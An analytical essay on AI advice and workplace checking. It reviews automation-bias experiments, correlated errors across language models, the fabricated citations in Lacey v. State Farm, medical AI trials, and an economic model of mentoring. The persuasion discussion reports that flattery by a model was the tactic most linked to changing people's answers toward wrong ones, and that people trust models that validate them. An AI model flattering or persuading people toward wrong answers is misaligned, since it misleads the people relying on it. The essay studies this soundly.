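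In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in Sánchez's review, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These differences overstate the harm from bad advice, because the higher figures include the help radiologists got from good advice.

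In one example of omission, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

Errors of omission may be the harder kind to guard against in an office. Suppose a lawyer asks a model to list the risky clauses in a contract and then checks every clause on the list. The lawyer may confirm that all of them are risky and still miss one that the model left out. A colleague who reads only the list will miss it too.

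### What happens when the AI is deliberately wrong

If a model is usually right, it is hard to tell whether people who follow it are being careless or sensible, so researchers make it give wrong answers on purpose. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles that tempt people into an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

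In the first study, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half its answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from it.

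Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean accepting an AI's answer without critically evaluating it, as distinct from using AI as an aid while still reasoning for oneself. The experiment shows that people followed wrong answers, but it doesn't quite show that they had stopped thinking. Some of them would have made the same mistake without AI, and others may have thought hard and failed to find the flaw. The fall in accuracy, from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% when the AI was wrong, is better evidence of harm than the follow rate.

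Another of Shaw and Nave's studies tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. Some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They still did much worse when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, looked at whether people answer at all, which most such experiments leave out. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants faced questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who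 could consult it declined 6%. In the third, when nothing was at stake, confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with access to AI, while accuracy fell by almost two-thirds.

| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct with right AI | Correct with wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Shaw and Nave, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Shaw and Nave, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |
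| Marcoccia and colleagues, nothing at stake | 28% | Not tested | 10% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, money at stake | 33% | Not tested | 17% |

The film questions are weak evidence of how often AI misleads people in practice, since the researchers picked them to make a particular model fail. Several stronger models answered most of them correctly. But the result on declining matters for how often colleagues consult each other. Someone who realises they don't know the answer has a reason to ask a colleague. If a plausible AI reply keeps them from realising this, they may never ask. The participants had no colleagues to ask, so this last step is an inference.

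Physicians are a better test of whether knowledge protects people. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. The researchers planted serious errors in one group's suggestions for three of the cases, and that group's diagnostic reasoning was less accurate. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may have helped without being enough. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues similarly found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations of the AI's reasoning.

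### Why a wrong answer convinces

A person who isn't sure of an answer usually hesitates or says so, but AI "speaks with confidence" and "carries few markers of doubt", as Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Fluency is some evidence of knowledge in a person, because it is hard to speak easily about revenue rules without having learned some, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong.

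The experiment with GPT-4.5 roughly tests how much the argument itself matters. Jones and colleagues gave some participants a conversation with the model and others only a one-line message claiming that a particular answer was correct. On the last question, where the model was always wrong, the message changed 17% of participants' answers and the conversation changed 42%. The experiment cannot show how much of this difference came from the model's fluency, the content of its arguments or the chance to ask questions.

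A model's agreeableness may add to the effect. When Jones and colleagues analysed the conversations, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. They did not assign flattery at random, so other things that accompanied it may explain the success. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that validated them more than a human would. A colleague who questions whether a figure is really revenue is less pleasant to deal with, but more useful when the figure is mislabelled.

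Citations let people check a model's advice, but people may still give up a correct answer if they think a source supports the model's wrong one. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

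Physicians who already find an answer convincing may read its sources more generously, which could explain part of that gap. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat a citation as a second check, because an answer can be wrong even when its source is genuine and relevant.

### Whether following the model is rational

There is a good argument that people should give a model's advice even more weight than they do. Suppose a model gets 95% of answers right and a reviewer working alone gets 80%. The reviewer would get more right by always accepting the model's answers than by always using their own, so accepting everything is the better policy unless they can tell which of the model's answers are wrong.

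Chanda and colleagues found that physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw a model's answers. The physicians corrected 110 of their own errors but abandoned 23 correct answers. Physicians can also lose accuracy by trusting a model too little. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, the median diagnostic score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

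Even the first study of cognitive surrender supports the argument. Participants' accuracy was 71.0% when the chatbot was right, 31.5% when it was wrong, and 45.8% without it. Assuming people would follow the chatbot just as readily however reliable it was, access to it would improve accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Any current model would easily exceed that.

Harm is also rare when the model is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and counts only 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The result was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI help. They switched to the AI's side of a key threshold 67 times, and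 38 of those switches replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

The argument mostly holds for average accuracy, but it fails as a defence of human checking. The company in the example would have had its 950 correct answers without the reviewer. The reviewer helps only by correcting some of the 50 wrong answers without spoiling too many of the right ones, and a reviewer who accepts everything corrects none. The lung pathology figures look less reassuring as evidence about checking, because 12 cases of harm among 120 wrong predictions is one in ten.

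Telling reviewers to be more sceptical doesn't solve the problem either. If 50 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, a reviewer who overrules 10% of them all at random will, on average, fix at most 5 wrong answers and spoil 95 right ones. Effective review depends on how much more often reviewers reject wrong answers than right ones, which an average weight of advice doesn't show.

In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. At those rates, people checking the 1,000 answers above would fix at most 10 errors and introduce about 69. This is only an illustration, since people might overrule a more reliable model less often, but it shows how good a checker has to be before overruling a strong model does more good than harm. A lasting loss of skill would make that standard harder to meet.

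Average accuracy also gives every error the same weight, though errors are seldom equally serious. Missing an overdose is far worse than querying a correct dose. A reviewer can query an answer or take it to a colleague without overruling it, which takes some time but leaves correct answers in place. To do this, the reviewer has to notice that they are unsure, and in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people with access to AI rarely admitted that they didn't know.

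## What changes when a model replaces the second person

It is hard for a reviewer working alone to overrule a strong model, but in many workplaces more than one person sees important work. A second person who misses many errors can still be useful if they catch some that the first person misses. When a model replaces that second person, the number of errors that get through depends on how many the model misses and whether the remaining person misses the same ones.

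### How much a second check adds

Suppose an analyst and a colleague each read a report with errors in it. The analyst misses 30% of the errors and the colleague misses 40%. If the colleague is as likely to miss an error the analyst missed as one the analyst caught, together they miss 40% of 30%, or 12%. The colleague's check cuts the errors that get through by more than half, even though the colleague misses more errors than the analyst does.

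Two people checking the same work rarely miss errors independently. Some errors are harder for anyone to see, and colleagues who learned the job in the same place may have the same blind spots. Errors that two checkers tend to miss together are called correlated errors, and they make the second checker less useful than its accuracy alone suggests.

The correlation between their misses, r, measures this overlap. For each error, score each checker 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. An error gets through only when both scores are 1, so the share that gets through is the average of the two scores multiplied together. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far the two scores rise and fall together. The averages here are the miss rates, p1 and p2. The covariance is r times the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability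 p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This gives:

share missed by both = p1·p2 + r·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula for two AI models that judge the same claims. In the analyst's case, the square root is about 0.22, so if r is 0.5, the two people miss 12% plus 11%, or 23%, of the errors. Without the colleague's check, 30% get through. The two together can never miss more than the better checker does alone, and here they reach that limit when r is 0.8. At that point the colleague catches none of the errors the analyst misses.

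Human colleagues' misses can be quite far from independent. In the 2026 trial of nurses' double checks, pairs missed about twice as many errors as they would have if their misses had been independent, which puts r at about 0.5. Some of the excess may come from social loafing rather than shared blind spots, but a model would still be replacing colleagues who check this way.

The table shows the share of errors that get through when the first checker misses 30%.

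| Second checker's miss rate | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | 16% | 23% |
| 20% | 6% | 10% | 15% |
| 10% | 3% | 6% | 10% |

Suppose the colleague misses 40% of errors and those misses correlate with the analyst's at r = 0.2, so 16% of errors get past both. A model that missed half as many, but whose misses correlated with the analyst's at r = 0.5, would let 15% through, so the swap would hardly matter. A model that missed only 10% would be a clear improvement however closely its misses matched the analyst's.

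The formula leaves out two things that matter in practice. It counts an error as caught if either checker notices it, even if nobody fixes it. It also treats the miss rates as constant, although the analyst may read less carefully because someone else will check.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Staff who don't trust one chatbot's answer can paste it into another, and many organisations now have one model check another's work. Neither check adds much if the models make the same mistakes.

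*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average; random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In a second set of results, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. When the researchers used one model to grade the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

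These percentages describe how alike two models' mistakes are once both are wrong, and r also depends on how often that happens. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r directly. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Across all pairs of models, r averaged 0.39. For a group of n checkers with an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes they are worth:

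independent votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)·r)

The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent models. The most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

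Kohli estimates that ten people doing the same tasks would be equivalent to four to six independent votes. That comparison is probably biased in people's favor, because the right answer in these tests was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a group of people could rarely all be wrong.

Voting doesn't correct mistakes that models share either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. But a majority vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

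An obvious remedy is to choose a checker from a different developer, and Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps. They had 15 open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, judge whether claims were true. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to judge the claims from each model's internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, r also fell, but the share rose slightly. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. A checker's accuracy therefore matters more than who made it.

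Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that 61 is larger than 72, both must be wrong about one of the claims. Checking for such contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the test, after a correction for their tendency to say yes. In the remaining cases, both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so the check could not distinguish these errors from correct answers.

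All these tests used short, fixed answers, and many of the models are now old. Kohli warns that correlations may differ in code review, where a checker must find the problem and describe it. Newer models miss less, but what they do miss will overlap more if the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues.

For an employee who used to ask a colleague, the overlap between a person's errors and a model's matters more than the overlap between two models' errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives reasons to expect the person-model overlap to be smaller in medicine. Burnt-out and tired doctors report more major errors, and doctors give too much weight to diagnoses they have met recently. A language model has neither problem, but it may invent facts or change its answer when the same clinical information is given in a different order. However, models learned largely from human-written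 text and may have picked up the habits of thought that mislead doctors. The paper therefore recommends that hospitals measure the overlap by testing doctors and models on the same cases instead of assuming that they will make different errors.

### When two colleagues ask the same model

A second checker who has consulted the same model as the first is more likely to repeat the first checker's errors than one who hasn't. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of questions, and two colleagues each accept its wrong answers 80% of the time, about the rate in Shaw and Nave's first study, and make no other mistakes. Each is then wrong on 4% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.16% of questions. Because they start from the same wrong answers, both are wrong on 3.2% (5% × 80% × 80%), which is twenty times as often. The correlation between their errors (r) is about 0.8,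 even if they never discussed the questions.

Their agreement is therefore almost useless as a check, because one colleague's answer is wrong 4% of the time and an answer they agree on is still wrong 3.3% of the time. Two people without a model might still do worse. If each was wrong on 20% of questions and the correlation between their errors (r) was 0.2, both would be wrong on about 7%.

The example also leaves out that a good shared model can correct mistakes many people make. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) is an experiment on cancer diagnosis in which some participants saw an AI model's predictions as they worked. It scored how many errors participants had in common, and the average score was 47.1 for those without AI and 25.7 for those who used it during the task. Part of this difference could reflect fewer errors overall. But majority voting also improved accuracy more in the groups with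 AI, which suggests that their remaining errors overlapped less. Even without AI, participants' errors were not independent. A majority vote among them was right 70.5% of the time, compared with the 75.6% that independent errors would have given.

A shared model can make colleagues' errors more alike if it mostly adds its own errors, or less alike if it mostly removes theirs. An accurate model that people sometimes overrule may mostly remove their errors.

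Two colleagues can also miss the same error because neither of them checked. People tend to feel less responsible for a task when others share it, which psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility." In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a synthesis of earlier research, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) write that unclear roles between people and AI systems can blur responsibility for decisions and make people complacent. A model might add to the confusion by making rough work look finished. Someone who receives a neat outline full of citations could reasonably assume that whoever wrote it had looked them up.

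### The invented citations in *Lacey v. State Farm*

That happened to a team of lawyers in California in April 2025. The order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025) comes with the lawyers' sworn statements, so readers can see what each lawyer thought the others had done.

Jackie Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm in federal court, and two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented her together. The two sides disagreed about which internal documents State Farm could keep confidential. The court had appointed a special master, a retired judge, to settle such disputes, and on 7 April he asked both sides for a further brief.

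1. On 9 April, a senior lawyer at Ellis George, who was busy preparing for another trial, emailed an outline of the brief to two lawyers at K&L Gates. The senior lawyer had researched it with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool and Google Gemini, but didn't tell them.
2. On 11 April, an associate at K&L Gates sent round a draft. The associate had verified the cases they found themselves, but not the ones from the outline, which they believed were "already cite checked".
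3. On 12 April, a partner at K&L Gates commented on the draft's arguments without going through its citations.
4. On 13 April, the senior lawyer approved the revisions and said Ellis George would finalise and file the brief. The partner presumed that this would include a check of the citations. The senior lawyer assumed that someone had already done one.
5. On 14 April, Ellis George filed the brief. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.
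6. That afternoon, the special master tried to read the cited cases, could not verify two of the citations, and emailed the lawyers. Within about two hours they sent a new version that fixed those two and still contained about half a dozen AI errors.

The associate had checked their own research and skipped only the citations from a senior lawyer at their former firm, whose standards they respected. The partner gave much the same reason for not checking. That kind of trust saves lawyers from repeating each other's work, and it is usually reasonable when the colleague has read the cases. Here the K&L Gates lawyers unknowingly extended it to the output of AI tools.

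At least three lawyers worked on the brief, but nobody looked up the outline's citations before filing, so all of them missed the errors. A fourth reader who also trusted the citations would not have helped. The special master caught the errors by searching for the cases in a legal database, a check that didn't depend on the AI tools or anyone's reputation.

Even after the special master warned the lawyers about two citations, they resubmitted the brief with only a narrow correction. The partner thought the problem was probably limited to those two citations, and blamed it on trouble with uploading the brief. In his order, the special master called the resubmission perhaps the most egregious of the lawyers' failures. He threw out their briefs, denied them the documents they wanted, and made the two firms pay $31,100. He also admitted that the false citations had persuaded or at least intrigued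 him, and had almost ended up in a judicial order.

A single example doesn't show how often this happens, and lawyers skipped citation checks long before they had AI. But human researchers rarely invent cases, and skipping a check was less risky when the usual mistake was a wrong page number.

### Trials in which a model checks people's work

The lawyers used AI to produce the work, and nobody checked it. Models have done much better when organisations used them to check work, and the best evidence for this comes from medicine.

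The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over some of the double reading in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women, randomly assigned to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the AI-supported group, the system therefore helped radiologists read every mammogram and replaced the second radiologist for some women.

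The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one is due, or within two years.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

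The difference in interval cancers could be chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was more than 20% worse, and the results rule that out. The increase in the share of cancers found was statistically significant, but it may overstate the benefit, because this share also rises when screening finds slow-growing cancers that would not have become apparent before the next appointment. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), earlier analyses of the trial found that AI support increased cancer detection by 29% and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

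This is good evidence that an organisation can remove many human second checks without letting more errors through. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, and the system both sorted and marked the scans, so Gommers and colleagues cannot say how much each function contributed. A hospital that dropped the second reader without giving the first one any help might get a different result.

In the largest of these studies, the model was added without replacing anyone. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) analysed over 334,000 colonoscopies at hospitals and clinics for US veterans. The researchers randomly chose 42 of these facilities to receive a device that highlights possible polyps on the screen during the procedure, and compared them with 97 others. The share of colonoscopies in which endoscopists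 found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the device and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The difference between those changes is about one more patient with a detected adenoma for every 20 colonoscopies. Earlier studies in everyday practice had mostly found no benefit.

GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection improved by a similar amount at every level of skill, even among endoscopists who had found adenomas in over 65% of procedures. Dominitz had expected the device to help weaker endoscopists most. Since the best ones also improved, the device was evidently flagging adenomas that even good endoscopists miss.

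The benefit to patients is less certain. The device did not significantly change how often endoscopists found cancer itself, and the researchers lacked data on the size of the extra polyps, many of which may have been harmless. They also didn't know in which procedures endoscopists had used the device. Half of the 124 endoscopists who answered a survey thought it gave too many false alarms, although they did not remove more harmless tissue than their colleagues at other facilities. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an editorial published with the study that called such devices a "second pair of eyes" but raised the concern that trainees would rely on them.

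Sometimes there is no colleague for a model to replace. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients alone. She heard a whooshing sound in a baby's chest and says that on any other day she would have sent the child home. She credits an AI tool that double-checks her work with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

AI Consult reads the clinician's notes during the visit and gives advice unprompted. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which was already fairly old. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when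 the clinician had the tool. But treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, though this could be due to chance.

One reason for the weak effect on patients may be that clinicians often didn't follow good advice. The experts also reviewed 1,000 visits in which the tool had issued a red alert, its most serious warning. They considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of these visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts thought their response was unjustified in 72%. In the formula, these problems would count as caught by the model, even though a warning that nobody acts on helps the patient no more than a missed problem would.

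An earlier study at Penda Health, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The company had encouraged clinicians to use it, while the later trial added no incentives or enforcement, which might explain some of the difference in results. The two studies also measured different things, and fewer errors in the records don't necessarily mean fewer failed treatments. Agweyu and colleagues add that Penda already had regular audits and peer review, so there were probably fewer errors left for the tool to catch.

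### When replacing a colleague lets more errors through

Of these three medical systems, only the one in MASAI replaced a human check, and just for part of the work. The other two added a check, which is much safer. If a model misses fewer errors than a person working alone, adding it can't increase the number missed, provided someone acts on its warnings. This holds even if the person becomes less careful, because the pair can't miss more errors than the model alone.

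Adding a weaker model can increase the share of errors missed. Suppose an analyst who missed 30% of errors alone starts to rely on a model that misses 40%, and the analyst now misses 50%. If r is 0.5, the two together miss 32%, slightly more than the analyst used to miss alone. The British breast-screening readers overlooked more cancers when the AI failed to flag them, which suggests that such a large drop in the analyst's detection rate is possible.

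When a model replaces a colleague, the effect on errors depends on what the colleague used to catch. The swap should reduce errors if the colleague was rushed or deferential and the model is more accurate and has access to the same material. Many second checks are probably rushed or deferential, as the example of the nurses with two signatures and one real check suggests. The swap should increase errors if the colleague had information the model lacks, such as why some rows in a spreadsheet are blank, or if the model misses the same things as the person who did the work.

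The second problem is worst when the model also did the work. If an employee drafts a report with a model and then asks the same model to check it, the model may fix some errors but is likely to miss many of its own. The employee is then the only independent checker, whereas previously a colleague would also have checked the work.

Replacing the second person with a model may still be an improvement if the model's drafts are good enough. Suppose a person's draft contains ten errors, and the author and a colleague, checking it independently, together miss 12% of them, leaving about 1.2. If a model's draft contains only four errors and the employee misses 30%, the same number remain. But if the model's errors are more plausible and the employee misses half, two remain. Few workplaces have the three numbers needed for this comparison: how many errors the drafts contain, how many each checker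 misses, and how many of the same errors both checkers miss.

The medical trials also differ from ordinary office use in how the model receives the work it checks. The screening system scored every mammogram, the colonoscopy device monitored the whole procedure, and AI Consult reviewed the notes without being asked. A chatbot that helps an employee word one clause of a contract has usually not been given the rest of it. A company could have a model review every contract before it goes out, and the trials suggest that this could catch many errors.

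Companies are less likely to add such a check if they don't know they have lost one. The MASAI researchers chose to remove some second readings and counted the cancers that screening then missed. When staff gradually stop asking each other questions, nobody decides to remove a check, and each person may still assume that a colleague has looked.

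## How mentoring and tacit knowledge are affected

When a law partner strikes a clause from a junior's draft, the client gets a better contract and the junior learns what was wrong with the clause. A model that checks the draft may improve the contract just as much, but the junior learns only if the model explains the change and the junior reads the explanation. The partner may not need a junior at all if a model can write the draft.

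### Simple work in exchange for teaching

A new lawyer cannot yet do a partner's job, but can search documents, check citations and write first drafts. In return, the junior receives wages and teaching from the partner, who corrects the drafts and lets the junior watch how an experienced lawyer decides which risks matter. The economist Gary Becker explained in *Human Capital* (1964) that juniors usually bear much of the cost of such training by accepting low pay, because a firm that paid to teach skills other employers value could lose its investment if the worker left for a competitor.

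Suppose a junior's drafts are worth $60,000 a year to the firm, the junior earns $50,000, and the partner spends $10,000 worth of time on teaching. The firm breaks even. If a model can produce the same drafts for $5,000 a year, the junior's drafts are worth only $5,000. Because teaching still costs $10,000, the junior would have to work without a salary and pay the firm $5,000 a year for it to break even. The firm may still hire juniors because it will need partners in ten years, but its competitors can hire the people it trains.

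Something like this may be happening at Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as saying that the company hires more very experienced people than before because "the returns on intuition are much greater". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work. The quotation supports less than the headline claims, since a company can hire more senior people and still take on juniors.

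Mentoring can also suffer when juniors keep their jobs but take their questions to a model instead of a senior colleague, a shift some of Anthropic's senior engineers have noticed. These juniors still hand in drafts, which may be better than before, but their seniors no longer hear what confuses them and so have less idea what to teach.

### Ide's model of who learns from whom

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models how this exchange could affect a whole economy. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices start out the same, while experts differ in skill. Each expert produces output by combining their skill with a fixed amount of routine work. Machines do the routine tasks that can be automated, and novices do the rest. A novice who works for an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert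 in the next period.

Each expert needs more than one novice, so there are not enough novices for every expert, and the least skilled experts get none and produce nothing. Novices accept lower wages from better experts because they expect to earn more later. Wages cannot fall below zero, and even at zero, more novices want to work for the very best experts than there are places. Ide suggests that this shortage of places helps explain why McKinsey accepts only 0.6% of applicants, though he grants that such firms also screen for ability.

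Novices can offer top experts only their labour in exchange for training, and automation makes that labour less valuable. They cannot borrow the money to pay for a place instead, because the expert's knowledge is tacit. Nobody can specify it in a contract, so a court could not check whether the expert had passed it on. It also stays in the novice's head, so a lender could not repossess it if the novice stopped paying. Nor can the expert enforce a claim on what the novice later earns from it.

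The model's economy grows because each good expert trains several novices, who then replace less skilled experts:

growth factor per period = (novices per expert)^θ

Here θ lies between 0 and 1, and is larger when the number of experts falls off more slowly at higher levels of skill.

Ide shows that automation can harm juniors' learning even if every junior still gets some practice, which many people worry AI will take away. When machines take over more of the routine work, output rises at once, partly because they do the tasks better than novices did. Top experts also need fewer novices, and the rest go to less skilled experts, who can then start producing. But those novices learn from weaker mentors and become worse mentors themselves, so growth slows permanently even though nobody loses a job.

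Ide illustrates this with an example in which each expert employs 1.7 novices before the new automation and 1.2 after it, θ is 0.5, and machines are twice as productive as novices. Before the change, the best 59% of experts have novices; afterwards, the best 83% do. Growth falls from 30% per period to 10%. Output t periods after adoption, as a multiple of what it would have been without the new automation, is:

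1.41 (better machines) × 1.19 (more experts at work) × 0.84^t (worse mentors)

| Periods after adoption | Output compared with no adoption |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

By the time output falls below what it would have been without the machines, everyone who was working when the experts adopted them has left the workforce. The total loss can exceed the gain if future income is given enough weight. Top experts still automate because they cannot charge novices the full value of the novice positions they cut.

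Ide chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and they aren't estimates for any real economy. The result also depends heavily on a few assumptions, perhaps most importantly that an expert can oversee only a fixed amount of work. If automation lets a top lawyer run three cases instead of one, the lawyer might employ more juniors in total even though each case needs fewer, and growth would speed up. Growth also speeds up in the model when a technology creates new tasks for novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but acknowledges that this evidence doesn't track where the affected juniors end up.

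The basic model also treats all routine tasks as equally instructive, though a junior banker who no longer has to format slides may lose very little. In the model, novices learn tacit knowledge by working with experts and learn nothing from machines. This may be reasonable for industrial robots, but a language model can explain its work.

There is some direct evidence that working beside experts helps people learn. Ide cites research by Emanuel and colleagues at a Fortune 500 firm, where younger engineers received more feedback when they worked near experienced colleagues and later wrote better code.

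### Surgical trainees who could only watch

Surgeons started to need less help from their trainees before generative AI existed. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matt Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, describes two years of observing open and robotic surgery at American teaching hospitals and interviews with trainees elsewhere.

In open surgery, the surgeon needs an assistant. A trainee starts by holding tissue out of the way, then closes wounds, and over the years takes on harder parts of the operation while the surgeon stands across the table. A surgical robot lets the surgeon control the instruments alone from a console. The trainee can operate only if the surgeon hands over control, and the surgeon has good reason not to, because a beginner is slower and makes more mistakes. Many trainees have therefore spent most of a robotic operation watching.

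A minority of trainees became competent anyway, through what Beane calls "shadow learning". They specialised in robotic surgery early and got less general training as a result. They practised on simulators and studied recordings of operations. They found chances to operate near the limits of their ability with little supervision, which hospital norms and policies discouraged.

The robot made no decisions and automated none of the surgery, so the study is evidence about what happens when an expert stops needing help, whatever the reason. It closely matches the first half of the problem in law or finance. Nobody had decided to train fewer surgeons, the trainees kept their posts, and each surgeon made a sensible choice for each patient. But Beane observed and interviewed people without testing their skills, so the study doesn't measure how much worse the average trainee became.

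Juniors can usually teach seniors how to use new technology. In *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI* (2024), Kellogg and colleagues tested how far this holds for generative AI. In the summer of 2023, they interviewed 78 junior consultants who had just used GPT-4 for a business problem in an experiment. They asked the consultants how they would deal with the risks that might worry their managers.

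The juniors' suggestions often rested on a shallow understanding of what the model could do. They proposed changing how people worked on a project and mostly overlooked changes to the AI system itself or to how the firm deployed it. A senior who relied on their guidance could have come away with a false sense of safety. Almost everyone was new to these systems at the time of the interviews, and today's juniors probably know them better. The researchers also did not measure whether the suggestions would have failed in practice. Still, being comfortable with a tool doesn't mean knowing where it goes wrong, which will be harder for a junior who has been taught little about the profession itself.

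### Whether firms are hiring fewer juniors

If seniors need less help, firms will probably hire fewer juniors. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could take on or speed up.

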